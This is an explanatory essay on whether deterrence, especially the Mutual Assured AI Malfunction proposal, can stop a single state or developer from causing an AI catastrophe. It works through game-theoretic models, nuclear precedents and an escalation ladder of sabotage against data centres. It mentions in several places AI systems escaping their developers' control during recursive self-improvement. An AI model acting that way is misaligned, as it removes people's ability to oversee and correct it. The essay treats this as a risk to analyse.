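# Can Deterrence Stop a Single Actor from Causing an AI Catastrophe?

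## Why might one actor with dangerous AI be enough for catastrophe?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Governments have used it mostly to prevent war, and since 1945 above all nuclear war. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now want to extend it to the states and companies that build very capable AI systems. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

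Such proposals stem from the worry that a single actor could cause some AI catastrophes. One developer might lose control of its system, or one attacker might use a capable system against everyone else. If so, other actors' caution may do little to prevent the catastrophe. Economists have studied problems like this for decades.

### The lowest dyke

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer published a paper on public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. He imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. As Michael Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest dyke, because once the sea breaches it the whole island floods. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the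 rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what the community gets. In this weakest-link structure, the outcome depends on the least careful actor, so one careless actor is enough to cause the harm.

In a best-shot structure, the outcome depends on the most effective actor, so one is enough to prevent the harm, and the rule becomes X = max xᵢ. To explain Hirshleifer's categories, the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If one country deflects it, all the others are saved too, and a second, weaker attempt adds nothing.

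Economists regard the weakest-link structure as more benign than the best-shot one. Brooks reproduces a textbook game that shows why. Two neighbours can each build a dyke at a cost of 1, and each gains 2 if both dykes stand. If both build, each comes out 1 ahead. Someone who builds alone loses 1, and someone who doesn't build gets 0 whatever the other does. Nobody benefits from a neighbour's dyke without building one too, so a person who expects the neighbour to build does best to build as well. The game has a second stable outcome, in which neither builds because neither trusts the other to. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least in weakest-link situations and most in best-shot ones, and their experiments strongly confirmed it.

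That reassurance depends on the shirker gaining nothing, and in AI development a shirker may gain a lot, perhaps by reaching a market or a military advantage first. Suppose a neighbour who skips the dyke while the other builds wins a prize worth 1.5. If the other neighbour builds, shirking now yields 1.5 and building yields 1. If the other neighbour shirks, shirking yields 0 and building loses 1. Each neighbour does better by shirking whatever the other does, so both shirk and end with nothing, when they could each have had 1 by building.

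*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one frontier AI developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. Because competitors would bear most of the cost, the paper predicts that developers will take far less care than is efficient. This prediction is based on incentives, and nobody has measured the shortfall. Expert opinion is consistent with it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 participants answered over several rounds and could revise their answers. They rated competitive dynamics and governance failure as severe risks, with a 14 to 17% chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual.

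Differences between the actors also matter. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's effort. In the weakest-link case, the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone, since nobody gains by exceeding it. Adding identical participants changes nothing, but if their costs differ, each newcomer may have the lowest ratio yet, and the system becomes less reliable as it grows. By this reasoning, a world with twenty capable AI developers would be more worrying than a world with three, mainly because twenty are more likely to include a reckless one.

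Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each run an independent 1% risk per year of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one of the ten cuts corners until its own risk is 10%, the total rises to about 17.8%. Even if the other nine then cut their own risks to zero, 10% would remain. This differs from Hirshleifer's island, where only the lowest dyke matters, because the nine careful developers still add to the danger. It is closer to what economists call a weaker-link good, where the lowest contribution matters most but the others also count. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, found such goods common in dealings between countries, and their examples include dykes and computer viruses.

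An attacker could cause a catastrophe without any developer losing control of its AI. The attacker needs only one system that is capable enough and poorly enough guarded, and can look for it across many developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong security gives limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can exploit. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that the world has to avoid loss-of-control accidents "anywhere on the planet".

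Brooks raises a good objection. An owner on Anarchia could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland side. This costs more, since in Brooks's example of two owners sharing a square island the full ring is one and a half times as long as the owner's stretch of coast, but his neighbour's negligence could then no longer flood him. The weakest-link structure holds only where people cannot protect themselves separately, and whether they can do so against AI depends on the harm. A bank can patch its software whichever company's model the attackers are using. A country can stockpile vaccines, though with less confidence that they will match the pathogen. If a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) had outgrown human control, it is hard to see how anyone could protect themselves separately. The claim that one actor is enough therefore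 applies to the worst cases, and more weakly to the rest.

AI safety is also partly a best-shot problem. One laboratory that found a reliable way to control advanced systems could publish it and help everyone, but other laboratories would still have to adopt it, so safety would still depend on the least careful developer. If a state can disable a dangerous project abroad, it doesn't need the owner's agreement, and one capable saboteur is enough. Much of the appeal of deterrence in AI comes from this prospect of replacing a weakest-link problem with a best-shot one. But the Harrison and Hirshleifer experiments suggest that people are most likely to leave the work to others in best-shot situations, and most states would gladly let someone else sabotage a nuclear-armed rival.

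### What a deterrent threat consists of

Deterring a project is different from stopping it by force. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which provided much of the theory of deterrence, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described deterrence as the exploitation of potential force. The deterrer persuades a potential enemy that restraint is in the enemy's own interest, and if this succeeds, the force is not used.

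Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an act, a distinction that goes back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by denial means making the act likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment means threatening the actor with harm beyond that failure. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives arming an ally to resist an invasion as an example of denial, and threatening the invader with economic sanctions as an example of punishment. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder wanted to bring deterrence and defence into one theory because technology had separated them. As Kirkus Reviews summarised his argument, the weapons that discouraged an attack could once fight it off equally well. The long-range bomber and then the nuclear weapon ended that. A country with a fleet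 of bombers could wreck the attacker's cities without being able to protect its own. Snyder's categories have lasted, and Yamashita uses them to analyse the Western alliance in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*.

MIRI's essay lists the parts common to every kind of deterrent threat. There is an unwanted act and a red line, which is the act or threshold meant to trigger the response. The deterrer needs the means and the will to respond, and the response must leave the other side worse off than if it had not acted.

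In his address of 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy expressed nearly all the elements of a deterrent threat in one sentence. He said the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a nation in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The unwanted act was a nuclear strike, and the red line was a launch from Cuba. The means were American missiles and bombers, and the threatened consequence was nuclear war. The will to carry out the threat was in doubt. In his book chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling pointed out that less than six months earlier Kennedy's own defence secretary had explained a strategy of controlled and flexible response, which was hard to reconcile with full retaliation for a single missile. Schelling still judged the threat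 "not entirely incredible", and thought that announcing it had made war somewhat more likely if a missile was launched.

Soviet leaders could count American missiles but had to guess whether the United States was willing to use them. Schelling therefore emphasized credibility, the degree to which the other side believes a threat. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the one who made it, and the other side knows this, but the threat can still work. Trucks stop for pedestrians who walk out in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more, if the driver believes the pedestrian will keep walking. Governments try to make their threats believable by limiting their own options, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would force them to fight.

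Deterrence also requires the other side to expect a better outcome if it complies. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy who holds back. If a state expects an 80% chance of attack if it crosses the line and a 70% chance if it does not, complying lowers its risk by only ten percentage points. Schelling also saw a limit on the whole method in people who will not respond to a threat because they cannot hear it, understand it or control themselves.

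### Acquisition, use and carelessness

Nuclear history is the usual evidence that deterrence can work. In August 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it dropped two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan could not retaliate in kind. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, any American president considering a nuclear strike had to consider how the Soviets would respond. The two countries eventually reached mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In the 1980 preface to his book, Schelling noted with relief that nobody had used an atomic weapon since Nagasaki, and that remains true.

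This is limited evidence, because something besides fear of retaliation in kind was also restraining the United States. It did not use the bomb again during the four years after Nagasaki when it still had a monopoly, or later in Korea and Vietnam, against enemies with no bomb of their own. Strategists of the time did not find the balance reassuring either. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, RAND Corporation analyst Albert Wohlstetter called it precarious and argued that deterrence in the 1960s would not be automatic and would take sustained effort and hard choices.

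A state may want to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, using it, or being careless with it, and the good nuclear record also covers only use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the American monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and Britain, France and China had theirs by 1964. There were also accidents. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Neither exploded. Soviet missiles had no bearing on that, because nobody had decided to drop the bombs, so there was no decision for a threat to influence.

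Acquisition, use and carelessness are harder to separate with AI than with nuclear weapons. A stored nuclear weapon harms nobody until someone uses or mishandles it. An advanced AI system might escape its developer's control during development, before anyone uses it, so acquiring it could itself be careless. A state that feared a rival's carelessness might then have to threaten the rival's whole project, including the parts that were run well. Deterring the use of a finished system looks more like nuclear deterrence, provided that the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose.

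Deterrence also leaves the actor able to flood the island and only gives them a reason not to. That may be enough to prevent a deliberate catastrophe, but it is much less likely to prevent an accidental one. Whether deterrence removes the danger from a single actor is therefore three separate questions, about acquisition, use and carelessness, and the answers could differ.

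## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would try to deter a rival from acquiring an AI system by threatening the project while the rival was still building it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed the idea. Hendrycks runs an American AI safety non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. The paper also proposes ways to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to keep a country economically and militarily strong, but critics have argued mostly about the deterrence.

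### Why rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project

The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Its argument starts from a dilemma, which Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, explains for general readers in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it can undermine its rivals' security, while a state that loses control endangers every state, including itself. Rivals are in danger either way, so they needn't work out which outcome is more likely before deciding to stop the project.

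In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why a state that controlled a superintelligence would threaten its rivals. With the only superhuman scientists and engineers, it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It could promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, for example.

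The most likely route to such a lead, in their view, is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and design their successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace. In 2025, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, put the United States' lead over China at roughly six months. During a recursion, people would have little time to check each new system before it built the next one, so it is also a likely way to lose control.

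Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. A government considering such a project would expect to spend billions of dollars, alarm its rivals and end up with nothing usable, so it wouldn't start. If every government reasoned this way, nobody would build superintelligence for the time being and no attacks would be needed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The word "any" makes this a best-shot arrangement, in which one willing rival is enough. That helps if the project really is reckless, but it also lets the most nervous rival set the limit for everyone. If five capable rivals each have an independent 20% chance of finding a given project intolerable, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. Some of those judgements would be wrong, and a misjudged project could still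 expect sabotage under this rule.

The three think the alternatives are worse. They argue that a voluntary pause would fail because no one could verify it and each side would fear the other's secret work. They also oppose an American dash for monopoly, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, had called for on the model of the Manhattan Project. Satellites would easily spot such a project, and a large share of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. In the paper's diagram of what could follow, China sabotages the project or lets it run, one country outpaces the other, and the leader keeps or loses control of the recursion. Every branch ends in escalation, in one country crushing the other, or in human extinction. One path leads to escalation even though the United States stays ahead, keeps control and never gets a superweapon,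 because China still treats the attempt as a bid to dominate it.

Much of this depends on whether a lead in AI would confer such power. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons for doubt. The leading countries may advance almost in step, a country that falls behind may steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces may remain safe from AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could open a large gap quickly. But deterrence only requires governments to believe that domination is possible. Delaney's later review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, therefore frames the premise as a claim about what China would expect. He notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that the present approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. A government that shared their doubts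 would have little reason to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and they rank the options from mild to severe. Espionage is the mildest and lets a state learn what its rival is doing. They compare the next option, covert sabotage, to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply are more severe, followed by physical attacks on the same targets, which they think governments would probably not need. The most severe option is to threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI.

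Most steps on the ladder are deterrence by denial, since they are meant to make the rival's bid fail. This form of denial is unusual because it involves attacking the rival's project instead of defending oneself. Only the top of the ladder is plainly punishment.

An escalation ladder lets a worried government object before it has to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja add that when talks have failed, an early and limited attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival has to recognize the attack, and training a large AI model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer may mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count this as an advantage, because a hidden attack causes less diplomatic trouble. But sabotage that nobody suspects can only delay a project, not deter the next one, because a developer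 who blames bad luck will try again.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same arrangement, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage", and argues that it may come about by default. In that account, the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves, but the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Russia fits this poorly because its own AI programme is weak, so other states would have little to sabotage in return. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

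### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that states are already in this position, but expect it to last only if governments maintain it. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A country with a good enough shield might have risked a first strike, so each accepted its own vulnerability. They want AI powers to agree, similarly, not to bury or fortify their largest data centres. They argue that fortification would be slow and extremely expensive, and that even a rumour of it could convince a rival that a bid for dominance had begun.

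*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to worry about fortification. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable and could make war more likely.

This is in tension with another part of the strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want developers to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, as closely as governments guard classified intelligence, so that terrorists can't get them. Developers would have to keep terrorists out while leaving a way in for a hostile power's intelligence services. One of Delaney's suggestions for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race is not to pursue the highest of five levels of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. This is hard to do safely,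 because terrorists could find the same gaps.

Several of the other measures would limit the damage if someone did attack. Governments should make it common knowledge that they are ready to use sabotage, and spell out the steps of the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should get better at cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles. And developers should build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger a city.

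A saboteur also has to leave ordinary AI alone, but a data centre running a consumer chatbot may look much like one running a recursion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they need not rely on spies. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations. More speculatively, they suggest that an AI system could inspect code on site and report only whether the developer had complied, whereas a human inspector might learn and leak trade secrets. Eventually, several states might share an off-switch.

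The three do not want the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify better. They expect self-interest to bring this about, because a state that wants the benefits of more capable AI has to reassure rivals who might otherwise sabotage it, which gives it a reason to open its projects to inspection. Delaney describes a hoped-for path in which the United States and China raise their capabilities slowly and together while the threat of sabotage continues, but he is less sure that the standoff would last long enough. If neither side could be confident that the other was complying, each would feel pressure to break out first, so the standoff depends on the same verification it is expected to produce.

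### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang encourage the comparison with MAD that the name MAIM suggests. They note that the early American attempt at a nuclear monopoly gave way to a standoff, and they expect attempts at an AI monopoly to end similarly. Wildeford and Delaney check the comparison by listing seven features they think made MAD work and asking whether AI projects share them.

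| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Visibility | The victim can see missiles coming in time to react | Developers may hide or disperse projects, and outsiders may misjudge how capable a system is |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | An attacker using AI could imitate another country's methods |
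| Retaliation survives | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what an advanced AI attack would leave intact |
| Retaliation succeeds | The attacker can't intercept the reply | Sabotage may fail, and the owner may rebuild or move the project |
| Control | Weapons stay inert until someone launches them | Developers may lose control of an advanced system |
| Mutual understanding | Both sides know all of this in advance | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

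They concluded that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and marked the other three features as doubtful.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, so its weapons must survive the attack and it must know who the attacker was. Under MAIM a state acts first against a rival's AI project that it sees as a threat, so it doesn't need a surviving arsenal. Attribution is also unnecessary, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it couldn't identify the saboteur. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they call preemption. But strategists usually reserve that word for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack, and call a strike to stop a rival from gaining a future capability a preventive attack.

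The reply deals well with surviving retaliation and with attribution. Wildeford and Delaney illustrated the attribution problem with attacks carried out using AI, such as a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. That makes it harder to deter the use of AI, but MAIM is meant to stop its development. They counted possible loss of control as a weakness, but it also gives a worried rival a reason to intervene. The remaining features matter as much to MAIM as they did to MAD. A rival still has to recognise a dangerous project and have an attack that works, and the developer has to know in advance that the rival can do both.

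Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful without stopping a determined rival altogether, just as MAD worked even though its assumptions did not fully hold. If states tied their threats to especially risky methods such as a recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. If it protected its project instead, it would have less money for research, and other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

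Because MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, its threat is in one respect harder to believe than MAD's. A state that carries out its threat under MAIM has to strike first, in peacetime, at a rival that can hit back, whereas a state retaliating under MAD has already suffered a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Fear of nuclear war might therefore keep a state from carrying out its threatened sabotage. Attribution still matters under MAIM, but mainly to the saboteur, who is safer if nobody can prove who did it.

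### Prediction and recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether the paper predicts that states will behave this way or recommends that they should. Delaney later returned to the question alone and concluded that it does both. In his descriptive version, Chinese sabotage or the threat of it will keep the United States from developing superintelligence unilaterally. In his normative version, the safest likely course is for the two countries to advance slowly together under that threat, and people who care about the outcome should try to bring this about.

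To estimate how likely the descriptive version is, he gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, and the result may be too low as a measure of deterrence, because a threat that worked perfectly would prevent the attacks that his second step requires.

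Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim more than a one-in-four chance, since they call MAIM the default regime. This is partly plausible, because leading AI projects need enormous data centres that their owners can't easily hide or protect, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But owners of a vulnerable project won't necessarily hold back. As evidence of how serious the danger is, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If so, fear of sabotage had not yet deterred those companies. Defenders of MAIM can answer that no company had reached the dangerous stage, and that governments will take over such decisions as companies approach it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also say their stalemate depends on states collectively recognising their situation. Until that happens, the safest description is that governments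 could sabotage one another's projects and might one day do so.

The recommendation could still be right. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a superintelligence project would tempt rivals to sabotage it whether or not anyone had endorsed MAIM, and that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race. On this view, an agreed escalation ladder and regular inspections would make an existing danger more orderly. Critics at the RAND Corporation call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defence.

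Whether a MAIM standoff is desirable depends on what one expects from the alternatives, and Delaney compares three futures. In the first, sabotage leads to a nuclear war between the United States and China. In the second, the two countries negotiate a long slowdown. He values this future as the chance of solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future both countries share. In the third, China doesn't interfere and the United States races ahead. He values this one as the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future under American dominance. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but may not if they think nuclear war would be bad enough to outweigh the benefit of a pause, or if they strongly prefer American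 dominance to a shared future.

One of Delaney's suggestions for people who prefer MAIM is to make China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence, and more worried about them. This fits poorly with the claim that the threat of sabotage already exists. If Chinese leaders are not yet alarmed, which Wildeford and Delaney think is possible, then spreading the idea of MAIM would help create the threat and the risk of war that comes with it.

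## When does the threat of sabotage make restraint the better choice?

A government that expects its rivals to sabotage a superintelligence project might still start one, because the rivals may not notice in time, may not dare to act, or may fail, and the prize may be worth the risk. A small model helps show how these chances combine. Nobody has measured the numbers in it, so they are illustrative and useful only for showing which quantities matter most and how much each would have to change to alter the decision.

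### The developer's choice

Let the developer be a state, counting its government and its AI companies as one actor. If it finishes the project, it gains G. If rivals stop it, it loses L, which includes the wasted money, the wrecked equipment and anything else the attack costs it. If it never starts, it gains and loses nothing. Rivals stop the project only if they detect it, are willing to attack it and succeed, so the chance that they stop it is

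s = d · w · k

where d is the chance of detection, w the chance that a rival attacks once it has detected the project, and k the chance that the attack works. On average, racing yields (1 − s)G − sL. That is better than nothing as long as

s < G/(G + L)

If d is 0.8, w is 0.5 and k is 0.6, then s is 0.24. With G at 100 and L at 20, the threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. Since s is below the threshold, the developer races, and its average return is 71.2. None of the three chances is especially low, but s is low because the rivals need all three things to happen.

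Improving only one of the three chances does little. Certain detection would raise s to 0.30, certain success to 0.40, and certain willingness to 0.48. Even if the rivals were sure to attack and sure to succeed, an 80% chance of detection would leave s at 0.80, just short of the threshold. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 94% for s to reach the threshold.

The rivals could threaten a bigger loss instead. At s = 0.24, L would have to exceed about 317, more than three times the value of the prize. In the model, denial raises s and punishment raises L, and a threat that is weak on one needs to be very strong on the other.

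The 0.24 is close to the 25% that Delaney gives for sabotage slowing American AI by six months or more, but the two figures measure different things. The last step in his estimate is the chance that the United States backs down, which this model is meant to explain.

Another weakness is that the threat ends once the developer finishes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could then prevent the strike, and so would have a veto over their strategy. This is why L has to be so large in the example, since the developer suffers that loss only 24% of the time and otherwise keeps the whole prize. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, still comes after a successful first strike. If rivals could impose a loss of 100 on a developer that had already finished, racing would return −4.8 on average, and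 the developer would hold back even with s at 0.24 and L at 20.

### The rival's choice

The rival's willingness to attack depends on a calculation of its own. An attack helps the rival only if it works and the project really was dangerous, so the rival attacks if

k · q · D > E

where q is the rival's belief that the project is dangerous, expressed as a probability, D is the harm the project would do to it, and E is what it expects escalation to cost. If D is 100, E is 30 and k is still 0.6, q has to exceed 0.5. The developer doesn't know exactly what the rival believes, so setting w at 0.5 amounts to guessing that the rival is as likely as not to be above that bar.

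Good defences therefore make attacks more likely to fail and can also deter them. If the developer halves k to 0.3, an attack is worthwhile only if q exceeds 1, which is impossible, so a rational rival doesn't attack. In the example, that protection is worth 28.8 to the developer, which is everything it loses from the threat. This gives it a strong incentive to fortify, which explains why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want an agreement against doing so.

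Doubling E to 60 has the same effect. Delaney's list of measures for people who prefer an American race includes a credible American commitment to retaliate severely against sabotage. A developer that can deter sabotage need not fear it, and nuclear powers are good at deterring attacks on their own territory.

A rival that fears a much greater harm needs much less evidence to attack. If D is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.05, and a rival just above it would attack a project it thought was about 95% likely to be harmless. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the harm at stake is subjugation or extinction, so the higher value of D is more realistic for anyone who accepts the paper's premises. Greater fear makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but it also makes mistaken attacks more likely.

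If superintelligence arrives gradually, the calculation changes again. Mazarr expects it to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would give one side hegemony. If the prize and the harm are divided into twenty steps worth 5 each, the developer's threshold for any one step is 5/25, or 0.2, so an s of 0.24 would deter it. But the rival gains at most 3 by stopping one step and still loses 30 by attacking, so it never attacks, and the developer can take all twenty steps. MIRI calls this salami slicing. Mazarr finds gradual progress reassuring because leaders who see no sudden threat have less reason to start a war, but in this example it also leaves MAIM unable to prevent the last step.

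David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, asked in April 2025 why states weren't already going beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage one another's AI projects. A low q is a simple answer. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese officials' views agree that, for now, the officials regard the competition as gradual and see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

### Fear of losing control

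G is 100 only if the developer keeps control of what it builds. Let p be the developer's own estimate of the chance that it loses control, and let that outcome be worth −500 to it. G is then 100(1 − p) − 500p, or 100 − 600p. At p = 10%, G is 40, and the chance of sabotage s needed to deter the developer falls from 83% to 67%. At p = 16%, G is 4 and the threshold is about 17%, so a 24% chance of sabotage is enough to stop the developer from starting.

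The threat changes the developer's choice only in a narrow range, though. If p is below about 15.6%, the developer races despite the threat, and if p is above 16.7%, it wouldn't build the system even without one. Doubling s to 0.48 lowers the bottom of the range only to 13.6%, so a developer that puts the danger at 10% will still race. It will stop if better evidence persuades it that the danger is 17%. At least with these numbers, persuading the developer of the danger works better than threatening it.

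All this assumes that if the developer holds back, nobody else builds the system. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which somebody will. Two states compete to deploy AGI, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs both states C, whoever caused it. In the simplest version the second state gets none of the prize, so the two payoffs are

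leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I

follower: −(1 − π)C

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when a state compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large C is. If V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.8 and C is 500, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each state tries to lead even though it expects a loss. If C were 5,000, the leader would expect to lose 930 and the follower 1,000, and each state would still try to lead. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the suicide region. The region grows with C because a worse catastrophe makes deployment unprofitable for a wider range of prizes but doesn't discourage any state from deploying.

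Tan points out that the side that holds back in a nuclear standoff survives. Its payoff is about 0 instead of −100, so the loss from catastrophe doesn't cancel out when comparing the two choices, and a worse catastrophe is a stronger deterrent. With the same numbers, a state choosing between −30 and 0 would refrain.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has more reason to race. If it believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.7, the difference adds 0.1 × 500, or 50, to the advantage of leading. Tan calls this extra advantage the saviour premium, and it means the people most afraid of a catastrophe may race the hardest.

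Tan's conclusion depends heavily on each state assuming its rival will deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study an earlier decision, in which two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. They find that if the perceived danger is greater than the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Fear of losing control therefore does little to restrain a state unless it thinks its own restraint will affect what the rival does.

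The threat of sabotage could make that first belief more reasonable, because a state that waits would have some chance of stopping the other. Neither model includes sabotage, but it is easy to add to Tan's. If each state has a chance s of stopping the other, and a state stopped this way loses only its 10, then leading is worth −10 − 20(1 − s) and waiting is worth −100(1 − s). Waiting is better once s exceeds 0.875. At s = 0.24 both states still race, and the size of the catastrophe still cancels out of the comparison.

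### Seven watchers

A developer usually has more than one rival, and under MAIM any of them may sabotage the project. Prevention is then a best-shot problem, meaning that one successful attempt is enough. If seven states watch the project and each independently has a 0.24 chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 0.85. That is just above the threshold of 0.83, so the developer now holds back. With six states, the chance is about 0.81, which is too low.

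Seven governments would probably not stay as willing to attack if each could leave the job to the others. Even a watcher that is certain of the danger gains at most 60 from attacking and loses 30 by doing so, and it gains nothing if another watcher would have stopped the project anyway. It therefore prefers to stay out once it thinks the others have a better than even chance of stopping the project. In the example, the six others have a combined chance of 0.81, so it stays out, and the others reason the same way. If each watcher has to decide without seeing what the others do, and each adjusts its willingness to attack until it is indifferent between attacking and staying out, the combined chance that the seven stop the project settles at about 0.55. With more watchers, it falls towards 0.5.

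The watchers' chances are also unlikely to be independent. They may rely on the same leaked documents or satellite pictures, so that either all of them detect the project or none does. Shared detection alone reduces the combined chance from 0.85 to 0.73, and adding more watchers cannot raise it above 0.80. If they all fear the same escalation, so that either all are willing to attack or none is, the combined chance is just under 0.5. If the same defences stop either all their attacks or none, it is about 0.58.

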